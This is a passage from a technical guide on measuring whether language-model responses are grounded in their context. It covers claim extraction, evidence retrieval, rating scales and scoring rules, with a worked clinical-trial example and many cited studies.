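4. **Ambiguity.** Label every reading that an ordinary reader might adopt. If the labels differ, mark the claim as ambiguous.
5. **Strength.** Fail a claim that is stronger, broader or more certain than the report. Pass a weaker one unless it would mislead. Attach examples of both.
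6. **Attribution.** If the report attributes a statement to someone, the summary must do so too.
7. **Conflicts.** The final report takes precedence over drafts. If two final documents disagree, the summary must mention it.
8. **Non-factual content.** Leave greetings and offers of help out of the count, but check any statement that the report lacks some piece of information.

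## Splitting the response into claims and finding the evidence for each

An evaluator with a written rule for what counts as support must still decide how much of the response to judge at once and which part of the context to judge it against.

### Response, sentence, span or claim

Judging the whole response takes only one decision, but the trial summary would get the same "ungrounded" label as a complete invention, and nobody could tell from the label which sentence to fix. One error is also easy to miss in a long, mostly correct response. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason for checking claims separately.

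A program can easily split a response into sentences, and Google Cloud's grounding check treats each sentence as a single claim. In an example from its documentation, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*, fails as a whole because Pitt wasn't in the film, even though Winslet was. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that sentences in biographies by ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 facts, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

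FaithBench's annotators marked spans of text, which show exactly which words are unsupported. Spans are harder to count because one annotator may mark "because of side effects" while another marks only "side effects" for the same error. And if the response leaves out a "may" that was in the context, there is no word to mark.

Claims avoid most of these problems, but extracting them costs money and introduces errors. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested both sentences and claims and chose sentences because of the cost. Claims were also harder for the models. In identifying which statements need checking, one simple prompt had a balanced accuracy of 78.0% on sentences and 68.2% on claims.

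FActScore made claim-splitting popular, although Min and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on summarisation and fact-checking. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then labelled each statement as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The score is the percentage of all statements, including irrelevant ones, that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71%. All three systems are obsolete, but many evaluators still follow the same procedure with newer models.

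### Extracting the claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that extracts claims in three stages, using a language model for each.

1. **Selection.** The model drops sentences that contain nothing to check and trims opinions from the rest. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars" loses "iconic". In the 396 chatbot answers that Metropolitansky and Larson used, human annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of sentences.
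2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar with two readings. It resolves them if the question and the nearby sentences make the meaning clear. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.
3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into claims that stand alone, and puts anything it has inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

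Discarding unclear sentences helps a fact-checker avoid false accusations. It works less well for measuring groundedness, because vagueness could raise a response's score. An evaluator can instead keep unclear sentences and label them ambiguous.

*CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example of the last stage. One sentence says that Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity came out in 1905 and that he won a Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which no one can check without knowing who "He" is, so the program replaces "He" with Einstein's name. The program also flags near-duplicate claims.

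The restored words should come from the response and the user's question, not from the context. Sentence 2 of the trial summary says that the stay was two days shorter "with the drug", without saying shorter than what. A splitter given the report might add "than with placebo", taking those words from the text that the response is supposed to be checked against. It might also correct a comparison that the response got wrong. To prevent silent corrections, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* copies claims word for word. But that leaves the pronoun in "It ended in July 2025" unresolved. Claimify's brackets seem the better compromise because they make the claim readable and let a reviewer see what the splitter added.

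The trial summary splits into eight claims:

| Sentence | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trial enrolled 412 adults | Supported |
| 1 | The trial took place in Lyon | Supported |
| 2 | The median stay [in the trial] was two days shorter with the drug | Supported |
| 3 | [The trial] ran at three hospitals | Supported |
| 3 | [The trial] ran in France | Outside-knowledge |
| 3 | [The trial] ended in July 2025 | Contradicted |
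| 4 | Eleven patients withdrew [from the trial] | Supported |
| 4 | [The eleven patients withdrew] because of side effects | Invented |

The report supports five of the eight claims. The last claim gives a cause, so it has to repeat the claim before it to say what was caused. If the number eleven were wrong, both claims would fail. Min and colleagues had the same problem with facts that depended on an earlier unsupported fact, and they let annotators label these facts irrelevant.

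A statement can be split into smaller and smaller claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" eventually yields "California exists", and their criteria for a good claim don't include how finely it is split. A workable rule is to split a statement only where the evaluator would want to know which part is unsupported.

### Errors in extraction

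Current models rarely misstate a response when splitting it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misrepresented the response and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense.

Omissions are a bigger problem. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods, all using GPT-4o. They broke each sentence into pieces of information, classified each piece as checkable or not, and checked whether the extracted claims included it.

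| Method | Claims that follow from the response | Checkable pieces captured | Uncheckable pieces kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims are almost all accurate, but they miss nearly half of what a grader should check. (GPT-4o also did the scoring here. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences themselves and agreed with 97% of its decisions about what the claims captured.) An omitted claim isn't scored. If the splitter skipped "because of side effects", the supported share of the trial summary would rise from 5/8 (62.5%) to 5/7 (71%), and the grader would miss the invented reason.

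Different splitters also produce different numbers of claims from the same text. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison by Wanner and colleagues in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. Two groundedness scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same splitter produced the claims.

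### Losing a condition

Suppose the summary had contained the sentence "With placebo, the median stay was 6 days." This is false, because the median in the report is 8 days for placebo and 6 for the drug. If the splitter drops "With placebo", the claim becomes "The median stay was 6 days", and a grader that finds "6 days" in the report may mark it as supported.

Splitting a claim can lose the connection between its parts. "Eleven patients on placebo withdrew" could become "Eleven patients withdrew" and "Some patients were on placebo". A report that doesn't say which group the eleven belonged to could support both of these, but not the original claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses this kind of error by using the parts of a claim (who, what, when, where, why and how) to find evidence, then scoring that evidence against the full claim.

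A claim taken out of a response often loses the details that show who a name refers to. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of a model's biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which says that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Outside the biography, "Ann Jansson won a medal" can be marked as supported because of a page about someone else with the same name. The claim needs enough detail to identify her, but adding her birth date and club would make evidence harder to find, because many pages that support the claim about the medal don't mention them.

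Gunjal and Durrett call a claim with the right amount of context a molecular fact. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim means what it meant in the response.
- **Minimality:** among the rewrites m that satisfy the first condition, it is the one that the most documents would support. If E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m, the evaluator picks the m with the largest |E(m)|.

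"Molecular Facts" tested several ways of adding context to claims, using 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. An automatic checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. It correctly rejected only 22% of the unsupported claims when they had no added context, and 39% when they were rewritten as molecular facts, which add just enough context for a claim to stand alone. The checker still accepted most of the unsupported claims, so careful splitting doesn't solve the problem of mixed-up identities. These biographies were an especially hard case, and a context about a single trial would cause far less confusion.

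To test whether context missing from a claim matters, Metropolitansky and Larson suggest writing a second version with all the context the claim could need, finding evidence for both versions and comparing the verdicts. The test is simpler for groundedness, because the context given to the model is fixed. If the verdicts differ, the short version left out something that matters.

### Turning one error into several

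The opposite mistake is to count one error more than once. "Because of side effects" is one invented detail, but a splitter might turn it into three claims: "Some patients had side effects", "Side effects led patients to withdraw" and "Eleven patients withdrew because of side effects". The summary now has ten claims instead of eight, and the share that is supported falls from 62.5% to 50%, although the summary's text hasn't changed.

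Over-splitting was the most common fault in the claims produced by *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a system for checking biomedical answers. It affected 12 of the 50 sets of claims inspected by hand, while 8 sets had claims that should have been split further. The paper calls over-splitting benign because a checker can still verify the pieces. This holds for finding errors, but less so for calculating the percentage of supported claims, which changes when the splitter divides unsupported parts of a response more finely than supported ones.

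Added context can spread an error too. If the splitter puts the wrong date in every claim by calling the trial "the trial that ended in July 2025", all eight claims fail. Gunjal and Durrett estimated how often this could happen by generating evidence that supported a claim's main fact but lacked one of the added details. They found that 9.6% of claims contained an unnecessary detail that made them fail when a simple prompt was used to add context, compared with 1.7% for a more restrained prompt from SAFE.

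### When splitting helps a grader

Splitting a response into claims shows where the errors are, but it doesn't reliably make the grader more accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies found improvements and others found declines. *MiniCheck* (2024) split statements into two to four facts each and passed a statement only if every fact passed. This required two to four times as many checks, but made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller checkers. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes/no questions lowered performance, mainly because some of the questions led the model to focus on side issues.

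In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) suspected that the evidence explains the conflicting results. They split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each claim. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true or false. The scores are macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two classes equal weight.

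| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with their correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with their correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third row is a clear improvement on the first, and it depends on labels that a real grader wouldn't have. Without those labels, even evidence that humans had picked for each claim didn't help. When Qwen predicted the labels itself, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. So Akhter and colleagues are right that repeating all the evidence is risky, but good evidence isn't enough if the grader mislabels the pieces.

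How well splitting works also depends on the type of error the grader is looking for. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared LLM judges that split an answer into claims with the same judges applying a list of criteria to the whole answer. On a set of common misconceptions that contradicted the reference text, splitting was at least as accurate for all four judges (97.5% against 94.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6). On one set where the faulty answers were only incomplete, splitting was 7 to 16 points less accurate, because a list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out. The misconceptions result is more relevant to groundedness, which concerns what the response contains, but an evaluator who also wants to measure completeness should split the reference text as well.

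The best reason to split a response into claims is to find out which part isn't supported. For short responses and a strong judge, checking sentence by sentence may be just as accurate and use less compute.

### The whole context or the cited passage

Many systems attach citations to their responses. The evaluator can then count a claim as supported if any part of the context supports it, or only if the passage it cites does.

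*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways to answer questions from research papers, uses the stricter test. GPT-5.4 checked each claim against only the passages cited for it, and a claim without a citation counted as unsupported. The whole run cost about $2. Repeating it changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts and moved the overall rates by up to four points, so small differences between systems on such a test are unreliable.

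A claim can pass when checked against the whole context but fail when checked against the passage it cites. If the trial summary cited the report's sentence about hospital stays for its claim that 412 adults enrolled, the report would support the claim, but a reader who followed the citation wouldn't find the number. Running both tests distinguishes unsupported claims from supported claims with bad citations. The presence of a citation doesn't indicate that a sentence is supported. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

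Checking against the whole context can also be too generous, because a search often returns passages that have nothing to do with the question. In *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people annotate more than 35,000 retrieved passages for 2,366 questions. Their main score credits only content grounded in the relevant passages, and no model exceeded 60%. The models tended to summarise too much of what the search had returned. When none of the passages was relevant, the models should have declined to answer, but the best model did so only 31% of the time.

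### Searching long documents

A long context may be too long for a grader to read at once, or too expensive to reread for every claim. The usual solution is to cut it into chunks, rank them by similarity to the claim, and give the grader the top few. Some trained checkers do this internally. Google Cloud accepts up to 200 texts of 10,000 characters each, and advises users to break up a large text and label each chunk with details such as its author and title. The labels matter because a chunk like "Eleven patients withdrew" doesn't identify the trial.

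Searching for evidence can change the score a lot. Min and colleagues built an automatic version of FActScore and compared its estimates with human scores. The human score for InstructGPT's biographies was 42%. With ChatGPT as the grader, the estimate was 82% without access to Wikipedia and 48% with retrieved passages. For Perplexity, however, the estimate was close to the human score either way.

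A chunk may also hold only part of the evidence. "Fewer than 3% of patients withdrew" follows from the trial report, since 11/412 is about 2.7%, but if the two numbers are in different chunks, the search has to find both chunks and the grader has to see them together. *VeriGraph* (2026), which checks the answers of AI agents that analyse data, uses the numbers in an answer to help find evidence. That works well for copied figures but would work less well for this claim, because the number 3 appears in neither chunk.

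If the search misses the right passage, the grader usually marks a supported claim as invented, which makes the response look worse than it is. It also mistakes a contradiction for an invention, because it never sees the conflicting text. A missing passage can also make a response look better than it is. Suppose a long report gives the median stays on page 3 and withdraws them on page 90 because of a data error. A grader that sees only page 3 will mark a claim that repeats them as supported. *The Warrant Gap* has a separate label for evidence that other text undermines, but its system doesn't solve the problem.

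Some errors can be found only by reading the whole source. In a sample of 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity, Min and colleagues found seven that became apparent only after reading the entire Wikipedia page, such as the claim that an actress had been in a film her page would have mentioned. In three other cases the annotators had made a mistake, typically because the fact wasn't on the person's own page. For example, one man's job at a newspaper was on the newspaper's page.

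As a low-effort safeguard, an evaluator can recheck failed claims against the whole context, or at least against many more chunks. This won't catch claims that wrongly passed, so the evaluator should also recheck a random sample of passing claims.

### Tool outputs and agent logs

When an AI agent searches databases, runs code or browses websites, the context builds up as it works. The evaluator has to save that context as it builds up, because a web page or database may change within an hour. The log should contain what the model actually received. If a query returned 500 rows and the software passed on only the first 50, a claim about row 300 is ungrounded, even if it's correct. The evaluator also needs to treat the agent's own earlier messages separately, because otherwise a claim the agent made up in its notes could count as evidence for the same claim in its final answer.

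The simplest case is a response based on a single tool output. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a chat system that answers questions about another model's predictions by calling functions and putting the results into words. They wrote the correct function output for each of 71 questions and checked whether the response preserved it. Responses did so in 93.6% of cases on one dataset and 91.5% on the other. They stress that a response can be faithful to a misleading tool output. It could also be faithful to the output of the wrong function, which is why they measured the choice of function separately.

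An LLM judge agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time, but over 91% of the responses were faithful, so a judge that marked every response faithful would have agreed at least as often.

In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser by looking at the screen. They recorded a screenshot at each step and judged the final answer only against those screenshots. In one case, a user asked what the medical website WebMD says about burnout. The agent reached only a page of loosely related search results, including one on "Diabetes Burnout", but answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, although nothing on the screen supported that claim.

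The benchmark has 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. Each task has a list of the information an agent must see before it can justify an answer. Gemini's agent appeared to complete 87% of the English tasks. In 70% of them all, it had also seen the necessary information, and in 56%, that information supported the main claims in its answer. So in about 14% of the English tasks, the agent saw the information it needed but made main claims that the information didn't support.

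Long series of screenshots are difficult to judge directly, so Nam and colleagues had the judge write down the visible evidence, match it to the claims, and then decide whether the claims were supported. With this written evidence, the judge agreed with humans on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on their length, compared with 58% to 72% when it judged the images directly. On a separate set of 126 runs, agreement was 91% with a kappa of 0.86. Because kappa is this high, lopsided labels can't explain the agreement, though they could for the chat system.

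The remaining disagreements had different causes. In one run, a product photo supported the answer, but the judge left the relevant details out of its written evidence, so the later steps couldn't use them. Better extraction would fix this error. In another run, a human annotator and a GPT judge accepted an answer based on search results, while Qwen and Gemini judges ruled that the agent should have opened the city's alerts page. Resolving that disagreement requires a rule about which sources count.

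## Choosing a scale and combining the parts into a score

After splitting a response and finding the evidence, an evaluator still has to choose which labels each part can get and how to combine them into a score. Some tools instead have a judge rate the whole response at once. Depending on these choices, the trial summary can score anywhere from 0 to 0.875, even if everyone agrees on what the report contains.

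### Yes, no and partly

The simplest scale has two levels, which leaves two raters using the same written rule only one boundary to disagree about. Databricks' judge returns "yes" if the response is grounded and "no" if it contains hallucinations, with a rationale that lists the supported and unsupported statements. Groundedness Pro, the stricter of Microsoft's two groundedness tools, returns true or false. The trial summary should get a "no" from Databricks' judge and a "false" from Groundedness Pro.

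Many evaluators add a middle level for sentences that are only partly supported. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe a contest between retrieval-augmented systems at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. Human judges and GPT-4o compared each answer sentence with the first passage it cited. GPT-4o's prompt defined the levels as follows:

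- **Full Support:** The citation supports "all of the information in the statement".
- **Partial Support:** The citation supports some parts of the statement, "but other parts are missing".
- **No Support:** Nothing in the statement has support in the citation.

The middle level, Partial Support, covers a very wide range. It would apply to sentence 3 of the trial summary, which has one supported claim out of three, to sentence 4, which has one out of two, and to a sentence with nineteen out of twenty.

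Raters also disagree about how much support is enough to count as partial. One answer described Taylor Swift as growing "less naive and more discerning" as she matured. The cited passage quoted someone calling her "way less naive" but contained nothing about her being discerning. The human judge chose No Support. GPT-4o chose Partial Support, which seems right.

This disagreement shows up in the totals. People judged 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages without seeing GPT-4o's labels:

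| | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |

If partial support counts as half a point, the average score is 0.53 for the human labels and 0.64 for GPT-4o's. The gap shrinks from 11 points to 5 if only full support counts, and grows to 17 if partial support counts as a pass. Most of the difference therefore comes from where the line is drawn between "none" and "partial". An evaluator who needs a single pass rate would do better to count partial support as a failure, although the totals can be similar even when the labels for individual sentences disagree.

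Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* describes a similar scale for whole responses, with 0 for a response that is "not grounded in the context at all", 1 for "partially grounded" and 2 for "fully grounded". A judge rates the response twice, using differently worded prompts, and the program halves each rating and averages the two. The trial summary should get 1 both times, for a score of 0.5, and it would get the same score if its only fault were the invented reason for the withdrawals. A score of 0.75 means that one prompt produced a 1 and the other a 2, not that the context supports three quarters of the response.

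### Ratings from 1 to 5

The levels of a five-point scale may not all measure the same thing, even though the scale looks more precise. *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, the source code of an evaluator for Microsoft's .NET programming platform, contains two sets of levels. The evaluator uses one set if it receives the user's question along with the context and response, and the other if it doesn't.

| Score | Without the question | With the question |
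|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Completely Ungrounded Response" | "Completely Unrelated Response" |
| 2 | "Contradictory Response" | "Related Topic but Does Not Respond to the Query" |
| 3 | "Accurate Response with Unsupported Additions" | "Attempts to Respond but Contains Incorrect Information" |
| 4 | "Incomplete Response Missing Critical Details" | "Partially Correct Response" |
| 5 | "Fully Grounded and Complete Response" | "Fully Correct and Complete Response" |

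Most of these levels describe a kind of fault, not an amount. Without the question, the trial summary fits both level 2, because it contradicts the end date in the report, and level 3, because it adds a reason for the withdrawals. The prompt has no rule for choosing between them, so two careful raters could agree about every claim and still give different scores.

A score of 3 also doesn't indicate how serious the additions are. Microsoft's examples of a 3 include an invented cause for a company's profits and an invented free case for a smartphone. A discharge summary would get a 3 whether it contained one invented drug allergy or several harmless embellishments.

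Level 4 measures completeness. If the context places a company's headquarters in Berlin, Germany, the answer "The company's headquarters are in Germany" gets a 4, although the context fully supports it. This conflicts with Microsoft's documentation, which treats completeness as a separate property with its own tool.

Supplying the question can even turn a failure into a pass. In the first set, a response that reports a 20% fall in profits instead of a 20% rise gets a 2. In the second, an answer that gives the wrong month for a festival and calls its international musicians local gets a 3. The default pass mark in Microsoft's documentation for its hosted evaluators is 3, which would fail the first response and pass the second if applied to these levels.

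Other five-level scales measure the amount of support. The levels in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, a page of judge prompts for Amazon's cloud service, run from "none" to "all". The levels in Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator*, the documentation for a tool that grades AI agents, combine amount with seriousness.

| Score, rescaled to 0–1 | AWS | Strands Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "none is faithful" | "significant fabrications or unsupported claims" |
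| 0.25 | "some is faithful" | "mostly unfaithful with some grounded elements" |
| 0.5 | "approximately half is faithful" | "both faithful and unfaithful elements" |
| 0.75 | "most is faithful" | "mostly faithful with minor issues" |
| 1 | "all is faithful" | "completely grounded in conversation history" |

AWS's levels are at least in a clear order, but raters need to know what to count. The report fully supports two of the trial summary's four sentences, or half, but five of its eight claims, which some raters would call "most". On the Strands Agents scale, the same summary could get 0 if the rater considers the invented reason a significant fabrication, 0.5 for mixing good and bad content, or 0.75 if the rater considers its errors minor.

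Averaging such ratings over many responses is also a problem because it treats every step on the scale as equal. On Microsoft's first scale, ten responses with unsupported additions average 3, the same as five perfect responses and five irrelevant ones. Publishing the share of responses at each level avoids this problem.

### Fractions and marked spans

A fraction of supported claims has a plainer meaning. Ragas calculates its main groundedness score as:

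score = number of claims the context supports / total number of claims

In its example, the context gives Albert Einstein's birth date as 14 March 1879 and describes him as German-born. An answer that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879 contains two claims, and the context supports only the first, so the score is 1/2 = 0.5. Two raters should usually get similar fractions if they use the same list of claims and the same rule for support, but they may not if they each split the response into claims themselves. The score is undefined (0/0) for a response without claims, such as "I can't tell from this report". An evaluator should count such responses separately, because a score of 1 would reward refusals and a score of 0 would penalize them.

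Google Cloud's support score also runs from 0 to 1, but it only "loosely approximates" the fraction of grounded claims. The answer that put Brad Pitt in *Titanic* had one grounded sentence out of two but scored 0.54 instead of 0.50. Another two-sentence answer scored 0.95, although Google's system found a supporting citation for both sentences. That score may reflect the checker's confidence, since it can't mean that one claim in twenty failed. Being 60% sure that a whole response is supported is different from finding that 60% of it is supported.

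Marked spans have no middle level, since a rater either marks a word or doesn't. But the marks are hard to turn into a number because raters can mark different amounts of text for the same error. Two raters might find the same two errors in the 36-word trial summary. One might mark only "July" and "side effects", which is 3/36, or about 8% of the words. The other might mark "ended in July 2025" and "because of side effects", which is 8/36, or about 22%. Counting errors, or responses with at least one error, is more reliable than measuring the length of the marked text.

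### The strict rule and the averaging rule

Suppose a response has n parts, and let sᵢ be 1 if the context supports part i and 0 if it doesn't. The two usual ways to combine the parts are:

- **Strict rule:** score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), which is 1 only if the context supports every part.
- **Averaging rule:** score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n, which is the fraction of parts that the context supports.

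The trial summary gets very different scores under these rules:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | At least one part fails | 0 |
| Fully supported sentences | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Supported claims | 5/8 | 0.625 |
| Sentences with half credit for partial support | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 | 0.75 |
| Supported claims, with outside knowledge allowed | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| Claims that the report does not contradict | 7/8 | 0.875 |

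Two of these methods give 0.75 for unrelated reasons. Half credit overrates sentence 3, since the report supports only one of its three claims. Allowing outside knowledge accepts "in France" but still counts both errors in full. A published score of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states the unit, the labels and the rule.

The last row uses DeepEval's default definition, which counts a claim as supported unless the context contradicts it. The default pass mark is 0.5, so the summary passes easily. With the `strict_mode` option, a perfect response gets 1 and anything else gets 0, so the summary would fail because of the wrong end date. But strict mode doesn't change what counts as support, so a summary whose only fault was the invented reason would still get a 1.

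Under the strict rule, partial support also has to count as 0 before the evaluator takes the minimum. Otherwise, a response with sentence scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would get 0.5 instead of 0. Calculating the strict score from labels for each part is safer than asking raters for a strict verdict on the whole response, because people may average the parts even when told not to.

### Weighted precision and recall

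When a system cites its sources, an average can also take account of missing citations. Thakur and colleagues gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. They then calculated two scores:

- **Weighted precision** = sum of the weights / number of citations
- **Weighted recall** = sum of the weights / number of sentences

In their worked example, an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that partially supports it, the second cites a passage that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. The weights add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

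Adding citations that don't support their sentences lowers precision, and leaving sentences uncited lowers recall. If the trial summary cited the report after every sentence, both scores would be 3/4 = 0.75. If it cited the report only after sentences 1 and 2, precision would rise to 2/2 = 1 and recall would fall to 2/4 = 0.5. If precision were the only score, a system could raise it by removing the citations from its doubtful sentences.

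To save money, the judges checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, so the two scores differ only if some sentences have no citation. Thakur and colleagues left how to score several citations per sentence to future work. Adding up the weights wouldn't work for recall, because one sentence with three good citations would get a recall of 3.

### How length changes the score

Under the strict rule, a long response is more likely to fail. Suppose the context supports each claim with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A response with n claims then passes with probability 0.98ⁿ:

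- For 10 claims, 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.
- For 50 claims, 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The averaging rule gives both responses an expected score of 0.98. The long response would need support for about 99.6% of its claims to pass the strict rule as often as the short one.

The long response's lower pass rate reflects what the reader will find, which is an average of one unsupported claim, compared with 0.2 in the short response. The pass rate is less fair for comparing two models, because a model can raise it just by writing less. Under the averaging rule, a model can instead raise its score by adding supported claims. If the trial summary repeated eight more facts from the report, its score would rise from 5/8 to 13/16, or about 0.81, even though it would still contain all the same faults.

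Real errors are rarely independent, since a model that misreads a date may base several claims on it. If errors always came together, so that 2% of responses were entirely wrong and the rest had no errors, 98% would pass whatever their length. If no response ever had more than one error, 80% of the 10-claim responses would pass and none of the 50-claim responses would. The figures of 82% and 36% are therefore only a guide. An evaluator comparing models whose responses differ in length should compare pass rates for responses of similar length, or report the number of unsupported claims per response.

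Response length also matters when an evaluator averages over a test set. Suppose one response has two claims, one supported, and another has 50 claims, 49 supported. The mean of the two response scores is (0.5 + 0.98)/2 = 0.74, but pooling the claims gives 50/52, or 0.96, because the longer response counts for more. The mean of the response scores weights every response equally and is usually better for describing what a typical user receives.

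### Whether finer scales bring LLM judges closer to people

There is little direct evidence about how many levels work best for groundedness, and experiments on other tasks have had conflicting results. In *ELITR-Bench*, a 2024 test of questions about meetings, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that these scores fell into only three groups when compared with human ratings (1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10), and therefore uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2. GPT-4 is long out of date, though, and a current judge might distinguish more levels.

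In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten much newer models and found a small advantage for finer scales. The models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted the ratings to a 1–7 scale to compare them with the averages of 10 to 15 human ratings. The typical error per sentence was 0.44 points with the fine scales (0 to 1 in decimals and 0 to 100) and 0.55 with the coarse ones (1 to 7 and −3 to 3). Average bias was also lower with the fine scales, at 0.08 compared with 0.15.

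Some of that advantage may be due to rounding. If the average human rating is 4.4, a judge that can give only whole numbers will miss it by at least 0.4. If the human averages were spread evenly between whole numbers, even a judge that always picked the nearest one would miss by about 0.25 on average. Judges using the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity too high, by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read the scale's zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. The choice of model mattered more than any other design choice.

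Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that human and model ratings agreed best on the scale with the smallest range. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the average human and model ratings using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher.

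| Scale | All items | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 |

Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so this result doesn't quite favour coarse ones. A rating of 3.7 out of 5 is as precise as 74 out of 100. The experiment shows the effect of the range of numbers, and the best range varied by task. The 0–100 scale was best for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the 0–10 scale was best for open-ended answers. Of the six tasks, summarisation is the closest to groundedness, but only 25 summaries were rated, too few to distinguish 0.582 from 0.567.

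A judge's own scores can change with the scale. On a larger set of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings agreed well across the three scales (0.895), but ratings from Mistral 7B, a small model, agreed much less (0.597). A team that changes its scale partway through a project therefore can't just rescale the old scores.

Only Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, rated groundedness itself, though on a single scale. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored a chatbot's answers about university exam rules from 0 to 2. The three people gave the same score to 90% of the 39 answers (Krippendorff's alpha 0.894). GPT-5.4 matched the human consensus on only 28 of the 39 answers (kappa 0.40), but its average score was almost the same as theirs (1.667 against 1.632) because its errors in each direction nearly cancelled out.

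Farinas and colleagues would use a seven-point scale in future work to get more precise ratings. That seems unlikely to help, because people already agreed with each other when using three levels, but the judge's ratings didn't match theirs. More levels would give the judge more ways to differ from people, unless each level was clearly defined.

None of these experiments compares a yes/no label with a finer scale for groundedness. Until one does, a good way to get a fine score is to give each claim a yes/no label and report the fraction that pass. Eight claims give nine possible scores, and anyone who doubts a score of 5/8 can look up the three claims that failed, which isn't possible when a judge directly rates the whole response 63 out of 100.

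### Weighting errors by severity

A fraction of supported claims treats an invented diagnosis and a misspelt street name as equal. One solution is to give different errors different weights. A metric documented by ax-foundry, a software project hosted on GitHub, gives each claim one of four weights:

- +1 if the context directly supports it
- +0.5 if it is right about the main subject but overstates certainty or has minor inaccuracies
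- 0 if the context has no evidence for it
- −1 if the context contradicts it

The score is the sum of the weights divided by the number of claims, with negative results set to 0. In the trial summary, five claims have a weight of 1, "in France" and "because of side effects" have a weight of 0, and "July 2025" has a weight of −1, so the score is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. An optional strict mode also gives −1 to claims without evidence, which lowers the score to (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25.

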